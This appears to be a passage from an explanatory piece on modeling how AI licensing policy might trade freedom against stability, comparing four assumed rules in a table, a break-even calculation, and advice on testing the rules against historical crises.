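Improving a variable that predicts instability may not make a country more stable. Infant mortality helps predict instability partly because it reflects how well a country is governed, so a vaccination campaign could save many babies without making a coup less likely. The historical data also come from countries where people did most of the policing and most of the work. If the causes of instability have changed since 2004, as Bowlsby and colleagues conclude, the AI transition could change them again.

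### Testing whether the rule matters

The most useful test is whether the choice of rule changes a decision. Suppose strict licensing of AI systems would permanently lower every country's freedom by 5 points but keep stability from falling below 45 in the invented shock. The table shows how the policy changes each country's final freedom.

| Rule | Strong democracy | Weak democracy | Autocracy |
|---|---|---|---|
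| 1. No link | −5 | −5 | −5 |
| 2. Full return | −5 | −5 | −5 |
| 3. Half returns | +2.5 | +2.5 | +2.5 |
| 4. Depends on regime | −5 | +4 | −12.2 |

Under Rule 3, licensing protects freedom everywhere. Under Rule 1, it only reduces freedom. Under Rule 4, it helps the weak democracy, but it hurts the autocracy by preventing a crisis that might have forced reform. An official who already wanted stricter controls could therefore justify them by choosing Rule 3, and readers might not notice that the result came from this assumption. (The table ignores temporary losses, which are a reason to prefer licensing under Rule 2, and deaths in the crisis, which could matter more than either.)

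The modeler should then vary the numbers. For Rules 2 and 3, the permanent loss is:

years below the threshold × points lost per year × share that never returns

If the crisis lasts one to five years, freedom falls by 2 to 8 points a year, and anywhere from none to all of the loss is later recovered, the permanent loss ranges from 0 to 40 points. In the original three-year shock, the total loss is 15 points, so licensing raises final freedom only if more than a third of that loss is permanent. This break-even point is more useful than a single forecast because people can debate whether emergency restrictions are that persistent.

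The choice of threshold can also change the answer. If the threshold is 46 instead of 40, licensing leaves stability just below it, and the policy subtracts 5 points under Rule 3 without preventing any loss. Less visible choices matter too. If an autocracy that gains 20 points follows the weak democracy's rule from the next year on, its expected final score under Rule 4 falls from 32.2 to 29.2, although the shock is the same.

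Finally, the modeler should test the rules on real crises. She could estimate each rule's numbers from crises before 2000, use them to predict changes in freedom in later crises, and then repeat the test with other dividing years, since a rule can do well in one decade by chance. Rule 1 is the benchmark because it predicts that freedom won't change. If a threshold rule doesn't predict better than Rule 1 on crises that weren't used to estimate its numbers, the modeler should leave the threshold out of the main model and include it only in an alternative run.
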